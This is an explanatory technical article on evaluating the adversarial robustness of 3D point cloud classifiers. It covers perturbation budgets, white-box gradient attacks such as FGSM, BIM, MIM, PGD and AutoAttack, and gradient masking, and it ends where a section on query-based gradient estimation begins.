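# White-Box Gradient Attacks and Black-Box Query Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classifiers

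## Point cloud classifiers, attacks on them and what a robustness score measures

A point cloud is a set of points in space, each with three coordinates, that traces the surface of an object or a scene. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and software can also sample them from the surface of a computer-aided design (CAD) model. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes a point cloud and outputs a category, such as chair, lamp or airplane. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, list self-driving cars, drones, robotics and healthcare among the fields that feed 3D data to neural networks. Like image classifiers, point cloud classifiers are vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes to their input. Moving the points slightly can make the network output the wrong category, even when a person would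 still recognise the object.

Two families of attack search for such movements. White-box attacks use the network's weights to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to move each coordinate to raise the network's error fastest. Query attacks use only the network's outputs on trial inputs. Robustness tests often run both, and their results can differ widely. The gap may mean that the model is robust, that its gradients are misleading, or that the query attack was allowed too few queries. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the classifiers work and what the scores measure.

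### From points to a category

The main difficulty in designing a point cloud classifier is order. A file lists its points in some sequence, but the sequence means nothing, and the network should give the same answer for every reshuffling. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, solved this with a design that most later classifiers inherit:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max { h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) } )

Here h is a small network that processes each point separately, using the same weights, and turns its three coordinates into a list of numbers called features (1,024 in PointNet). The maximum is the pooling step, which keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. The final network γ turns these 1,024 values into one score per category, and the highest score is the prediction. Because the maximum does not depend on the order of the points, the output doesn't either. On the same classification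 task, Qi and colleagues got 45.0% accuracy by sorting the points first, 83.8% with average pooling and 87.1% with max pooling. The full model, which adds two sub-networks to align the input and the features, reached 89.2%.

With max pooling, only the points that supply at least one maximum affect the model's output. These "critical points" are a minority of the input and roughly trace the object's skeleton. Deleting any of the others doesn't change the output. This helps explain why PointNet lost only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when half the points were missing, and why random jitter had little effect.

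An attacker does not jitter at random, though. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, report an ordinarily trained PointNet that fell from 88.3% accuracy to 1.3% under a gradient attack that moved no coordinate by more than 0.05, on objects spanning -1 to 1. A point outside the critical set can join it by moving far enough to overtake one of the maxima, so the attacker has more to work with than the skeleton. (Max pooling also sends the gradient for each feature back to a single point, which affects how gradient attacks move.)

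PointNet processes each point separately until the pooling step, so it does not directly capture local shape. Three successors that often appear in robustness tests do. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) picks well-spread centres by farthest point sampling, in which each new centre is the point farthest from those already chosen. It then groups the points within a fixed radius of each centre, runs a small PointNet on each group, and repeats the procedure on the results. DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), links each point to its k nearest neighbours (kNN), with k = 20, and computes features from the point and its offsets to those neighbours. It recomputes the neighbours after every layer, using distance between features instead of distance in space, so two legs of a table can become neighbours. The Point Cloud Transformer,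 or *PCT* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020), first samples and groups the points by kNN, reducing them from 1,024 to 512 and then 256. It then applies attention, in which each point's new features are a weighted sum over all the points, with weights computed from the features themselves. In both DGCNN and PCT, a tiny shift can swap one neighbour for another, and the gradient does not reflect that swap, which is one reason to examine gradient attacks on these models carefully.

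### The test data

Most published tests use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It is a subset of ModelNet, which *3D ShapeNets* (2014) built from 151,128 downloaded models in 660 categories. Crowd workers flagged mislabelled models, and the researchers then checked the models by hand. Experimenters usually sample 1,024 points from each model's surface and rescale the coordinates to fit between -1 and 1. Each test object accounts for 0.04 percentage points of accuracy. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so a difference of half a percentage point is too small to rank one defence above another.

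CAD models are clean and complete, unlike scans. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, built ScanObjectNN from scans of real rooms. It contains 2,902 objects in 15 categories, with holes, noise and, in the harder variants, pieces of the surrounding furniture. The hardest variant shifts, rotates and rescales the box that cuts each object out of its room. *Let Images Give You More* (2022) gives its size as 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds. Each scanned object appears in up to five versions, so the test clouds come from roughly 580 objects and are not all independent.

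| Model | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN, object only | ScanObjectNN, hardest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2% | 79.2% | 68.2% |
| PointNet++ | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% |
| DGCNN | 92.9% | 86.2% | 78.1% |
| PCT | 93.2% | – | – |

The ModelNet40 column follows the comparison by Guo and colleagues. The other two columns are results from Uy and colleagues, who trained and tested each model on the same variant. When they instead trained the models on ModelNet40 and tested them on ScanObjectNN, every model scored below 50% on the categories the two sets share. A model can therefore do badly on real scans even without adversarial inputs, and a ModelNet40 robustness score is weak evidence of performance on a real sensor.

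### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

Let X be a point cloud of n points, y its true category and c(X) the category that the classifier predicts. A perturbation δ assigns a displacement to each of the 3n coordinates. The shifted cloud X + δ is an adversarial input if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and c(X + δ) ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. If the model classifies an object correctly, meeting the second condition means changing the prediction. If the model already misclassifies the object, δ = 0 counts as a successful attack, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot exceed accuracy on unmodified inputs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong category, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

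How much change a given ε allows depends on the norm ‖·‖. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget limits how far each coordinate can move but not how many can move. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an ℓ2 budget limits the changes jointly, and the attacker can make small changes to many points or larger changes to a few.

Most experiments that compare gradient and query attacks use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On an object spanning -1 to 1, this is 2.5% of the width, or 2.5 centimetres if the object is one metre across. Each point may move anywhere inside a cube centred on its original position, and the corners of the cube are about 0.087 from that position.

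A budget of 0.05 lets points move about as far as the gaps between them. If 1,024 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.055. Moves of 0.05 are therefore enough to roughen a smooth surface and change which points count as neighbours.

Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. If all 3,072 coordinates move by 0.05, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 2.8. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.16, one of the values that Sun and colleagues test, an attacker could move every coordinate equally by less than 0.003, or move a single point by 0.16. Budgets also vary between papers that use the same norm. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) uses ℓ∞ budgets of 0.18 and 0.45, the larger of which is nine times the usual 0.05.

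Attackers can also add or remove points. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) sorts attacks into addition, deletion and perturbation, and *3D-ANC* (2025) draws much the same division. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms don't apply when the number of points changes, because they need a one-to-one match between old and new points. Researchers instead measure the distance from each point to its nearest neighbor in the other cloud, then take either the largest of these distances (the Hausdorff distance) or their sum (the Chamfer distance). The comparison between gradient and query attacks mainly concerns shifting points, where both families can search the same 3,072 coordinates under the same budget.

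### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and how much other information it gets depends on the attack. In a score-based query attack, the target returns its score for each category, or the loss, so the attacker can tell whether a trial shift helped slightly even when the predicted label stays the same. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only the predicted label, so the attacker can't tell whether a trial helped until the label changes. Both kinds of attack have a query budget, the number of model evaluations allowed per input, which Sun and colleagues set at 2,000.

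A transfer attack builds its inputs on another model, without needing to query the target, and often these inputs fail to fool the target. In the tables of *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, an early attack called 3D-Adv succeeds on nearly every input against the model used to build the inputs, but on only about 3% or fewer against the other models, even with the large budgets above. Transfer attacks alone are therefore a weak test of a defence.

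An attacker who holds the weights can also run any query attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. When a published table shows a black-box attack outperforming a white-box gradient attack, the gradient attack failed to find adversarial inputs that exist.

### What the scores count

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

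Users want to know the share of inputs for which no adversarial input exists within the budget. Robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on that share, and it may be a loose one, because the attack can miss adversarial inputs that exist. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) includes a baseline model with a clean accuracy of 70.99% on ModelNet40. Its accuracy is 63.82% under PGD, a standard gradient attack that takes repeated small steps, but 0.00% under three other white-box attacks that move points. The model would have seemed robust if tested only with PGD. The attacks do not all limit the change in the same way, so the zeros do not prove that PGD missed anything within its own budget, but they do rule out any general claim of robustness. The paper also reports an average of 21.10% over all eight of its attacks, which is hard to interpret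 because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

Many papers report attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and converting one to the other requires knowing which inputs the rate covers and what counts as a success. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the reported success rate is 60%. If only correctly classified inputs were attacked, robust accuracy is 0.90 × (1 − 0.60) = 36%. If the rate covers all inputs and counts the model's original mistakes as successes, robust accuracy is 1 − 0.60 = 40%. If it covers all inputs but counts only new mistakes, robust accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60 = 30%. Success rates for targeted attacks can't be converted, because an input classified into a wrong category other than the chosen one counts as a failed attack even though the model got it wrong.

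### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the model on adversarial inputs. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how far the model's scores are from the correct answer. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

minimise over θ: the average over (X, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y; θ) ]

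An attack tries to solve the inner maximization, and training tries to solve the outer minimization. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) approximates it with PGD and then updates the weights on the inputs that PGD finds. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's conditions fail for networks with max pooling or ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and relies on experiments showing that the procedure still works. PointNet uses both max pooling and ReLU units, so the theorem's conditions fail for it too.

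Sun and colleagues trained PointNet in this way on ModelNet40, with seven PGD steps per training input and ε = 0.05. Clean accuracy was 80.5%. Under a 200-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 16.1%, up from 1.3% for the ordinarily trained model, but the model still misclassified most of the attacked inputs.

The protection from adversarial training is also limited to the kind of change included in the training, so other kinds of attack may still succeed. *3D-ANC* reports that under one shape-preserving attack, a DGCNN keeps 12.5% accuracy with ordinary training and only 5.5% with adversarial training.

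### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can also fail because of gradient masking, which has little to do with robustness. Under gradient masking, adversarial inputs exist within the budget, but the model's gradients do not lead to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Attacks redesigned for each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

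An example with a single coordinate shows the mechanism. Suppose that the attacker may shift the coordinate by any t from -0.05 to 0.05, and that the classifier errs once t passes 0.015. Without a defence, the loss rises smoothly with t, and its slope at t = 0 gives the direction of the failure. Now suppose that a step before the model rounds t to the nearest multiple of 0.02. Every shift between -0.01 and 0.01 becomes 0, so the loss is flat there. Just beyond 0.01, the rounded value jumps to 0.02 and the classifier errs. A gradient attack that starts from the unmodified input finds a slope of zero and doesn't move, so the model appears robust even though a shift about a fifth of the maximum would fool it. The rounding has made the model slightly easier to fool, since the shift needed has fallen from 0.015 to just over 0.01.

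Athalye and colleagues use the term shattered gradients for cases where an operation in the model, such as rounding or a filter that deletes outlying points, has no derivative or a useless one. They get around this by running the model unchanged but computing the gradient as though that operation were a smooth function close to it. In the example, the attacker would ignore the rounding when computing the slope, recover the original upward slope and follow it over the edge.

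A second source of masking is randomness, which causes stochastic gradients. If a defence keeps a random subset of the points each time it runs, the gradient can differ between runs, and the attacker has to average over many of them. The third source is depth, which can cause vanishing or exploding gradients. Some defences repair the input in a loop before classifying it, and a gradient that passes back through many rounds can shrink to almost nothing or grow without bound.

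Gradient masking can be unintentional, since training alone can produce a model whose gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They did not believe that adversarial training with PGD caused obfuscated gradients in image classifiers. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether the same is true for point cloud models with kNN layers.

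Query attacks are useful here because they don't use the gradient. In the staircase example, a random shift within the budget fools the model 40% of the time, so at least one of five random tries succeeds with a probability of 92%. But a point cloud has 3,072 coordinates. If 30 of them each had to land on the right step, a random draw would succeed about once in a trillion attempts, and 2,000 queries would almost certainly fail. Practical query attacks search more cleverly, but they too need more queries as more coordinates have to be right, so a failed attack may only mean that it was allowed too few queries.

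## Running the gradient attacks: FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD

Most robustness tables for point clouds include at least one of four gradient attacks. FGSM moves every coordinate once, BIM repeats the move in small steps, MIM adds momentum from earlier steps, and PGD starts from a random position within the perturbation budget. Researchers designed all four for images, and the formulas need almost no change for point clouds. The settings need more care, because two attacks reported as PGD can differ greatly in strength.

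### The update rules

As before, X is the unmodified point cloud and y is its true category. The rules below treat X as an n × 3 array, with one row per point and one column per axis. The loss L(X, y) is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true category. The gradient ∇L(X, y) is also an n × 3 array, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching coordinate increases. The sign function replaces positive entries with +1 and negative entries with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

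The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇L(X, y))

Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so it rises by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the displacement of that coordinate. If no coordinate may move more than ε, this sum is largest when every coordinate moves the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. FGSM makes exactly this move, so it is the best possible attack on a linear model under this limit, and it needs only one gradient computation. Networks are not linear, so the gradient at the starting point can poorly predict the loss at a distance of 0.05.

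The basic iterative method (BIM) computes the gradient again after each small move. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined it as

X₀ = X
Xₜ₊₁ = Clip( Xₜ + α · sign(∇L(Xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and t counts the steps up to a total of T. Clip takes any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the nearest allowed value. Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255, set α to 1, and ran either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. With ε = 16 this gives 20 steps, so a pixel could reach the edge of its budget with four steps to spare.

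The momentum iterative method (MIM) comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

g₀ = 0, X₀ = X
gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(Xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(Xₜ, y)‖₁
Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Gradients can differ greatly in size from step to step, and dividing each by its norm puts them on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. With μ = 0 the method reduces to BIM, and with μ = 1, the value Sun and colleagues use on point clouds, g is the plain sum of all the scaled gradients so far. The rule has no Clip because Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, and T steps of that size cannot add up to more than ε.

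Momentum was mainly meant to help transfer attacks. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, using its weights, BIM and MIM both succeeded 100.0% of the time, so MIM could not improve on BIM there. When they tried the same adversarial images on a different model, Inception v4, BIM succeeded 22.8% of the time and MIM 48.8%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start:

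X₀ = X + U
Xₜ₊₁ = Π( Xₜ + α · sign(∇L(Xₜ, y)) )

U is an n × 3 array of random numbers drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Π is projection, which replaces an array outside the budget with the nearest array inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection and clipping give the same result, although *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists the use of projection instead of clipping as a difference between PGD and BIM. PGD differs from BIM in its random start and, in many papers, its step size.

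All four rules describe untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong category and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it. Code written for images usually forces every value into the valid pixel range, which needs to be changed because point coordinates can be negative.

### The first point cloud versions

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) applied the one-step and iterative attacks to PointNet and PointNet++. They considered three ways to limit a step. The first is the signed step described above, which limits each coordinate. The second divides each point's gradient by its own length, so every point moves the same distance but can move in any direction. The third divides the whole gradient array by its ℓ2 norm, so points with larger gradients move further. The main tests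 used the second with ε = 0.05 per point and the third with ε = 1 for the whole cloud, and the iterative attacks took ten steps.

| Attack success rate on ModelNet40 | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| One step, limit on the whole cloud | 58.8% | 36.5% |
| Ten steps, limit on the whole cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| One step, limit on each point | 40.0% | 31.0% |
| Ten steps, limit on each point | 88.1% | 96.6% |

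Liu and colleagues attacked only the objects that the models classified correctly, about 90% of the test set. For PointNet with the whole-cloud limit, the success rates therefore correspond to a robust accuracy of about 37% after one step and 9% after ten.

The iterative attack caused more errors than the one-step attack while moving the points less, because it chose better directions over its iterations. On a subset of 16 easily distinguished categories, it raised PointNet's error rate to 74.2%, compared with 39.8% for the one-step attack. Its average displacement had an ℓ2 norm of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for the one-step attack.

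PointNet++ looks more robust than PointNet in the one-step rows but less robust in the ten-step rows, so testing with FGSM alone can rank two models in the wrong order.

### Choosing the norm and the loss

If all three of a point's gradient entries are nonzero, a signed step can only move the point towards one of the eight corners of a cube. Despite this restriction, Liu and colleagues found little difference in success between their three versions when they ran them iteratively. The visible results differed more, because the whole-cloud limit lets a few points with large gradients move far from the surface. *PWAVEP* (2026) likewise reports that early FGSM and PGD adaptations in general succeed often but leave conspicuous outliers.

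The size of the budget can matter far more than its shape. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) ran 20 steps of PGD on an ordinarily trained PointNet and measured 80.02% accuracy with an ℓ2 limit and 11.35% with an ℓ∞ limit. A figure labelled only "PGD-20" could mean either. Even a stated ℓ2 budget may need converting. Sun and colleagues give theirs as a value δ that they multiply by √(3n), so for a cloud of 1,024 points, δ = 0.16 allows an ℓ2 norm of about 8.9, which is about 55 times δ.

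The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. When a model is almost certain of the true category, the cross-entropy is nearly flat and its gradient is tiny. A very confident model can produce gradient entries so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the attack then does not move those coordinates. Entries that are small but nonzero do no harm, because the sign function discards their size.

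Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published image defence for which almost every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they divided the model's category scores by a constant before computing the loss, PGD became much more effective. The division makes the model less confident but leaves every prediction unchanged. The same check takes one line of code on a point cloud classifier.

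A loss that ignores the scale of the scores avoids the problem. Let z be the scores before the model converts them to probabilities. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the highest wrong score minus the true score, so it is positive exactly when the model errs. It still grows and shrinks with the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference of scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

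DLR = −(z_true − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

Multiplying all scores by ten scales the numerator and denominator of DLR equally, so its value doesn't change. In a comparison on image models, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher under CW than under DLR on some models, and CW was never the stronger attack by more than 5 points.

### Step size and the distance an attack can travel

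An attack's step size α times its number of steps T gives the maximum total distance it can move a coordinate, counting any backtracking. Sun and colleagues ran BIM, MIM and PGD for 200 steps each with a budget of ε = 0.05, but they used a larger step size for PGD (α = ε/10 = 0.005) than for BIM and MIM (α = ε/T = 0.00025). A coordinate could therefore travel at most 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05 under BIM or MIM, which equals the budget. Under PGD it could travel up to 200 × 0.005 = 1.0, twenty times the budget, while projection kept it within ε of its original value.

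With step size α = ε/T, a coordinate reaches the edge of its budget only if it moves in the same direction at every step. If it first moves the wrong way, or has a zero gradient for some steps, it ends short of the edge. Adding steps doesn't help, because each step becomes proportionally shorter.

Max pooling makes this a practical problem. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the maximum of two values, 0.50 and 0.48, and may change each by at most ε = 0.05. The lowest achievable maximum is 0.45, because the first value cannot go any lower. At any moment only the larger value affects the maximum, so only it has a nonzero gradient.

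FGSM computes the gradient once. It lowers the first value to 0.45 and leaves the second at 0.48, which is now the maximum. More than half of the decrease in the first value therefore did not lower the maximum.

With 200 steps of 0.00025, BIM lowers the first value to 0.48 in its first 80 steps. After that, the two values alternate as the larger one, and the remaining 120 steps lower each by 0.015, so the maximum ends at 0.465. Changing the number of steps cannot lower it further, because each step reduces the sum of the two values by ε/T. The sum therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.93 for any T, and the larger of two numbers that add up to 0.93 is at least 0.465.

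PGD with steps of 0.005 has no such limit. Starting from the original values, it needs ten steps to bring the first value to 0.45 and six more to do the same for the second, so it reaches the optimum of 0.45 after 16 steps. An unlucky random start can raise this to 36, still far fewer than 200.

Momentum compensates for MIM's short steps in this example. With μ = 1, the running total still contains the first value's gradient after the second value has become the larger. From then on both entries of the total are nonzero, so both values move at every step. The first moves 200 times and the second about 120 times, so both end within one step of 0.45. MIM does well here because each value has to move in only one direction. If the right direction changed partway, the old gradients would slow it down.

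PointNet's max pooling produces 1,024 features, and the gradient for each goes only to the point that currently supplies the maximum. When an attack lowers a feature, another point soon supplies the maximum instead, and FGSM can't adjust because it takes only one step. Raising a feature is easier because the attacker can keep pushing the same point. In Sun and colleagues' comparison of pooling operations, FGSM was weakest against max and median pooling, which fits this explanation.

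Points that supply no maximum in the max pooling have a gradient of zero, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, a gradient attack can't move them. If all 1,024 points had moved by 0.05, the ℓ2 norm of the change would have been 1.6. In their experiments, the one-step attack with a per-point limit averaged 1.2, which corresponds to roughly 580 moving points. An iterative attack can move other points, but only after they start to supply a maximum.

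The short-travel problem also affects adversarial training. When PGD has fewer than ten steps, Sun and colleagues set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so their seven-step training attack can move a coordinate by at most ε from its starting point. With ε = 0.05, a coordinate that randomly starts at an offset of −0.03 can get no further than +0.02. About half of the coordinates start with an offset opposite to the direction the attack pushes them and cannot reach the edge of the budget, so the model trains on somewhat weaker inputs than ε suggests.

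Iterative attacks have no standard step size or number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of ε/4, for a total travel of 5ε. *3D-ANC* runs one iterative attack for 100 steps of 0.02 with a clip threshold of 0.5, and another for 100 steps of 0.003 with a threshold of 0.08. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) reports that iterative attacks without restarts are highly sensitive to step size, and that using a random step size gave better results than standard PGD on two image datasets.

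Croce and Hein ran PGD with and without momentum on 43 image models, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 most often performed best. A step of 2ε, which can move a coordinate from one edge of the budget to the other, worked best mainly on defences that masked their gradients. If very large steps beat moderate ones in a test, that may be a sign of gradient masking.

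### One step against many on current models

Alonso and colleagues tested five ordinarily trained classifiers on ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per object. The two newest are PointMLP and CurveNet. CurveNet gathers local features along curves through the point cloud.

| Accuracy | Unmodified | FGSM | BIM | PGD, 20 steps, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.95% | 62.84% | 14.42% | 11.35% |
| PointNet++ | 91.25% | 73.46% | 18.19% | 11.55% |
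| DGCNN | 91.41% | 80.88% | 23.18% | 7.50% |
| PointMLP | 89.67% | 77.11% | 24.35% | 10.78% |
| CurveNet | 90.32% | 84.72% | 69.45% | 63.90% |

The paper gives no ε for these tests, so the figures can be used to compare attacks within the table but not with results from other papers. FGSM misses most of the adversarial inputs that the iterative attacks find. Under FGSM, DGCNN also appears 18 points more robust than PointNet, but under PGD it is the weaker of the two.

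CurveNet's 63.90% accuracy under PGD could mean that the model is harder to fool or that PGD is failing on it. When Alonso and colleagues instead added 100 points and used gradients to place them, accuracy fell to 0.41%. That attack has a different budget, so the drop doesn't prove that PGD missed adversarial examples, but CurveNet is clearly not robust in general.

There is better evidence that 20 steps were too few for PointNet. In the same table, a transfer attack that averages the gradients of several other models and adds momentum reduced PointNet's accuracy to 2.35%. If that attack had the same budget as PGD, then PGD failed to find existing adversarial inputs for at least 9% of the test objects, even though the model was undefended and PGD had full access to its weights.

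### How many steps and how many restarts

The simplest way to choose the number of steps is to keep raising it until accuracy stops falling. Sun and colleagues did this for adversarially trained PointNets with different pooling operations. For most, accuracy levelled off at around 200 steps, but with median pooling, which keeps the middle value of each feature instead of the largest, accuracy was still falling after 1,000.

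They also tracked the loss on ordinarily trained models, averaging 100 runs from random starts, and found that it took many more steps to rise under median pooling than under max or sum pooling. The likely reason is that an attacker can lower a maximum by pushing down only the few values near the top, but lowering a median by the same amount means pushing down every value between the old median and the new one. Values are usually packed most densely in the middle, so there are many to move. Each small move also makes a neighbouring point the median, and the gradient then has to start again from there.

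When PGD increases the loss slowly, both adversarial training and the later robustness evaluation suffer. Seven steps of PGD do not find strong adversarial inputs for a median-pooled PointNet, so training on them does little to make it robust. The trained model had 84.6% clean accuracy, the highest of the three fixed pooling operations, but only 7.5% robust accuracy under a 200-step attack. An evaluation with few steps would have missed much of this weakness.

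An attack may still miss adversarial examples even when the curve is flat. Croce and Hein observed that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps at a value below the best attainable, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Restarts address this by running PGD several times from different random positions. An object counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right in every run.

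*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of steps to 100 lowered an adversarially trained image classifier's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, with a sampling error of about three points either way, so part of the drop may be chance. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise notes that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially on models trained for robustness.

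A thousand restarts usually take too much computation, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses only three. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so ten restarts of 200 steps on all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects take about 4.9 million of each. Stopping the attack on an object as soon as any run succeeds reduces this number without weakening the test. So does checking the prediction at every step rather than only at the last, because an attack can reach an adversarial input and then move away from it.

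### AutoAttack

Choosing an attack's settings by hand leaves room for mistakes and for choices that flatter the results. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for image classifiers, to remove those choices. Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size and the best loss have both stayed the same since then, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best input found so far. This lets it explore the budget with large steps early on before refining the result with smaller ones. One version maximises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted form of DLR against nine wrong categories in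 turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction instead of the largest loss within a budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a score-based query attack with 5,000 queries. It can succeed when masked gradients cause the other attacks to fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 image models from 35 papers, without tuning it for individual defences. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure for all but two of the models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them.

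AutoAttack needs changes before it can run on point clouds. It assumes inputs between 0 and 1, so a tester has to shift and rescale coordinates that run from −1 to 1, which turns a budget of 0.05 into 0.025. Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels, and an unordered set of points has no such blocks. APGD and the DLR loss, which correct the step-size and loss failures described above, carry over directly.

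### Different steps for different points

The signed step moves a coordinate with a negligible gradient just as far as one with a large gradient. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, replace this with a weight for each point and a step size for each cloud, in a method called WAAttack. The weight of point i is

ωᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ / (‖g‖∞ + ξ)

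where gᵢ is the gradient for that point's three coordinates, ‖g‖∞ is the largest absolute entry in the whole gradient array, and ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A point with a tenth of the gradient moves a tenth as far.

WAAttack adjusts its step size according to how well the last step worked. It minimises a CW-type loss that falls as the model approaches an error, and measures each step's improvement as a share of the initial loss. With a limit of 50 steps, an improvement above 4% leaves the step size unchanged, a smaller improvement multiplies it by 1.6 to speed up the search, and no improvement multiplies it by 0.8. An extension called SubAttack splits the points at random into four groups, tries a step on each of the 15 possible combinations of groups, and keeps the one with the best trade-off between lower loss and visible distortion.

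Chen and colleagues compared both methods with eight earlier attacks under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16. The rows below show the ModelNet40 results for both methods and for SI-Adv, one of the fastest earlier attacks.

| Attack | PointNet: success | ℓ2 norm | Time | DGCNN: success | ℓ2 norm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-Adv | 100.0% | 0.56 | 0.99 s | 100.0% | 1.10 | 0.75 s |
| WAAttack | 100.0% | 0.18 | 0.26 s | 99.7% | 0.33 | 0.18 s |
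| SubAttack | 100.0% | 0.16 | 0.98 s | 100.0% | 0.30 | 0.98 s |

WAAttack needs about a third of the displacement and a quarter of the time that the earlier attacks need. The success rate had little room to improve, because the earlier attacks already fooled these undefended models almost every time. Tests with one component removed suggest that the weights account for most of the reduction in distortion, while the adaptive step size raises the success rate and saves time.

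One of these tests also shows that a scaling choice can greatly weaken an attack. When Chen and colleagues divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient instead of its largest entry, success on DGCNN fell from 99.7% to 64.1%. The ℓ1 norm adds up thousands of entries, so dividing by it shrinks the weights and the points barely move in 50 steps. The 64.1% figure alone could make DGCNN look more robust than it is.

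In a robustness test at a fixed budget, lower distortion has no value in itself because every change within ε counts equally. Success rates near 100% on undefended models don't show whether weighted steps would find adversarial inputs that PGD misses on an adversarially trained model at ε = 0.05.

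## Estimating the gradient from queries: SPSA and natural evolution strategies

A query attack can take the same signed, projected steps as PGD if the attacker finds a substitute for the gradient. The most direct way is to shift each coordinate slightly in turn, evaluate the loss again, and divide the change in loss by the size of the shift. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this takes 3,072 evaluations plus one for the starting cloud, so a budget of 2,000 queries is too small for even one complete gradient. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives a figure of 268,204 queries per gradient for an ImageNet classifier.

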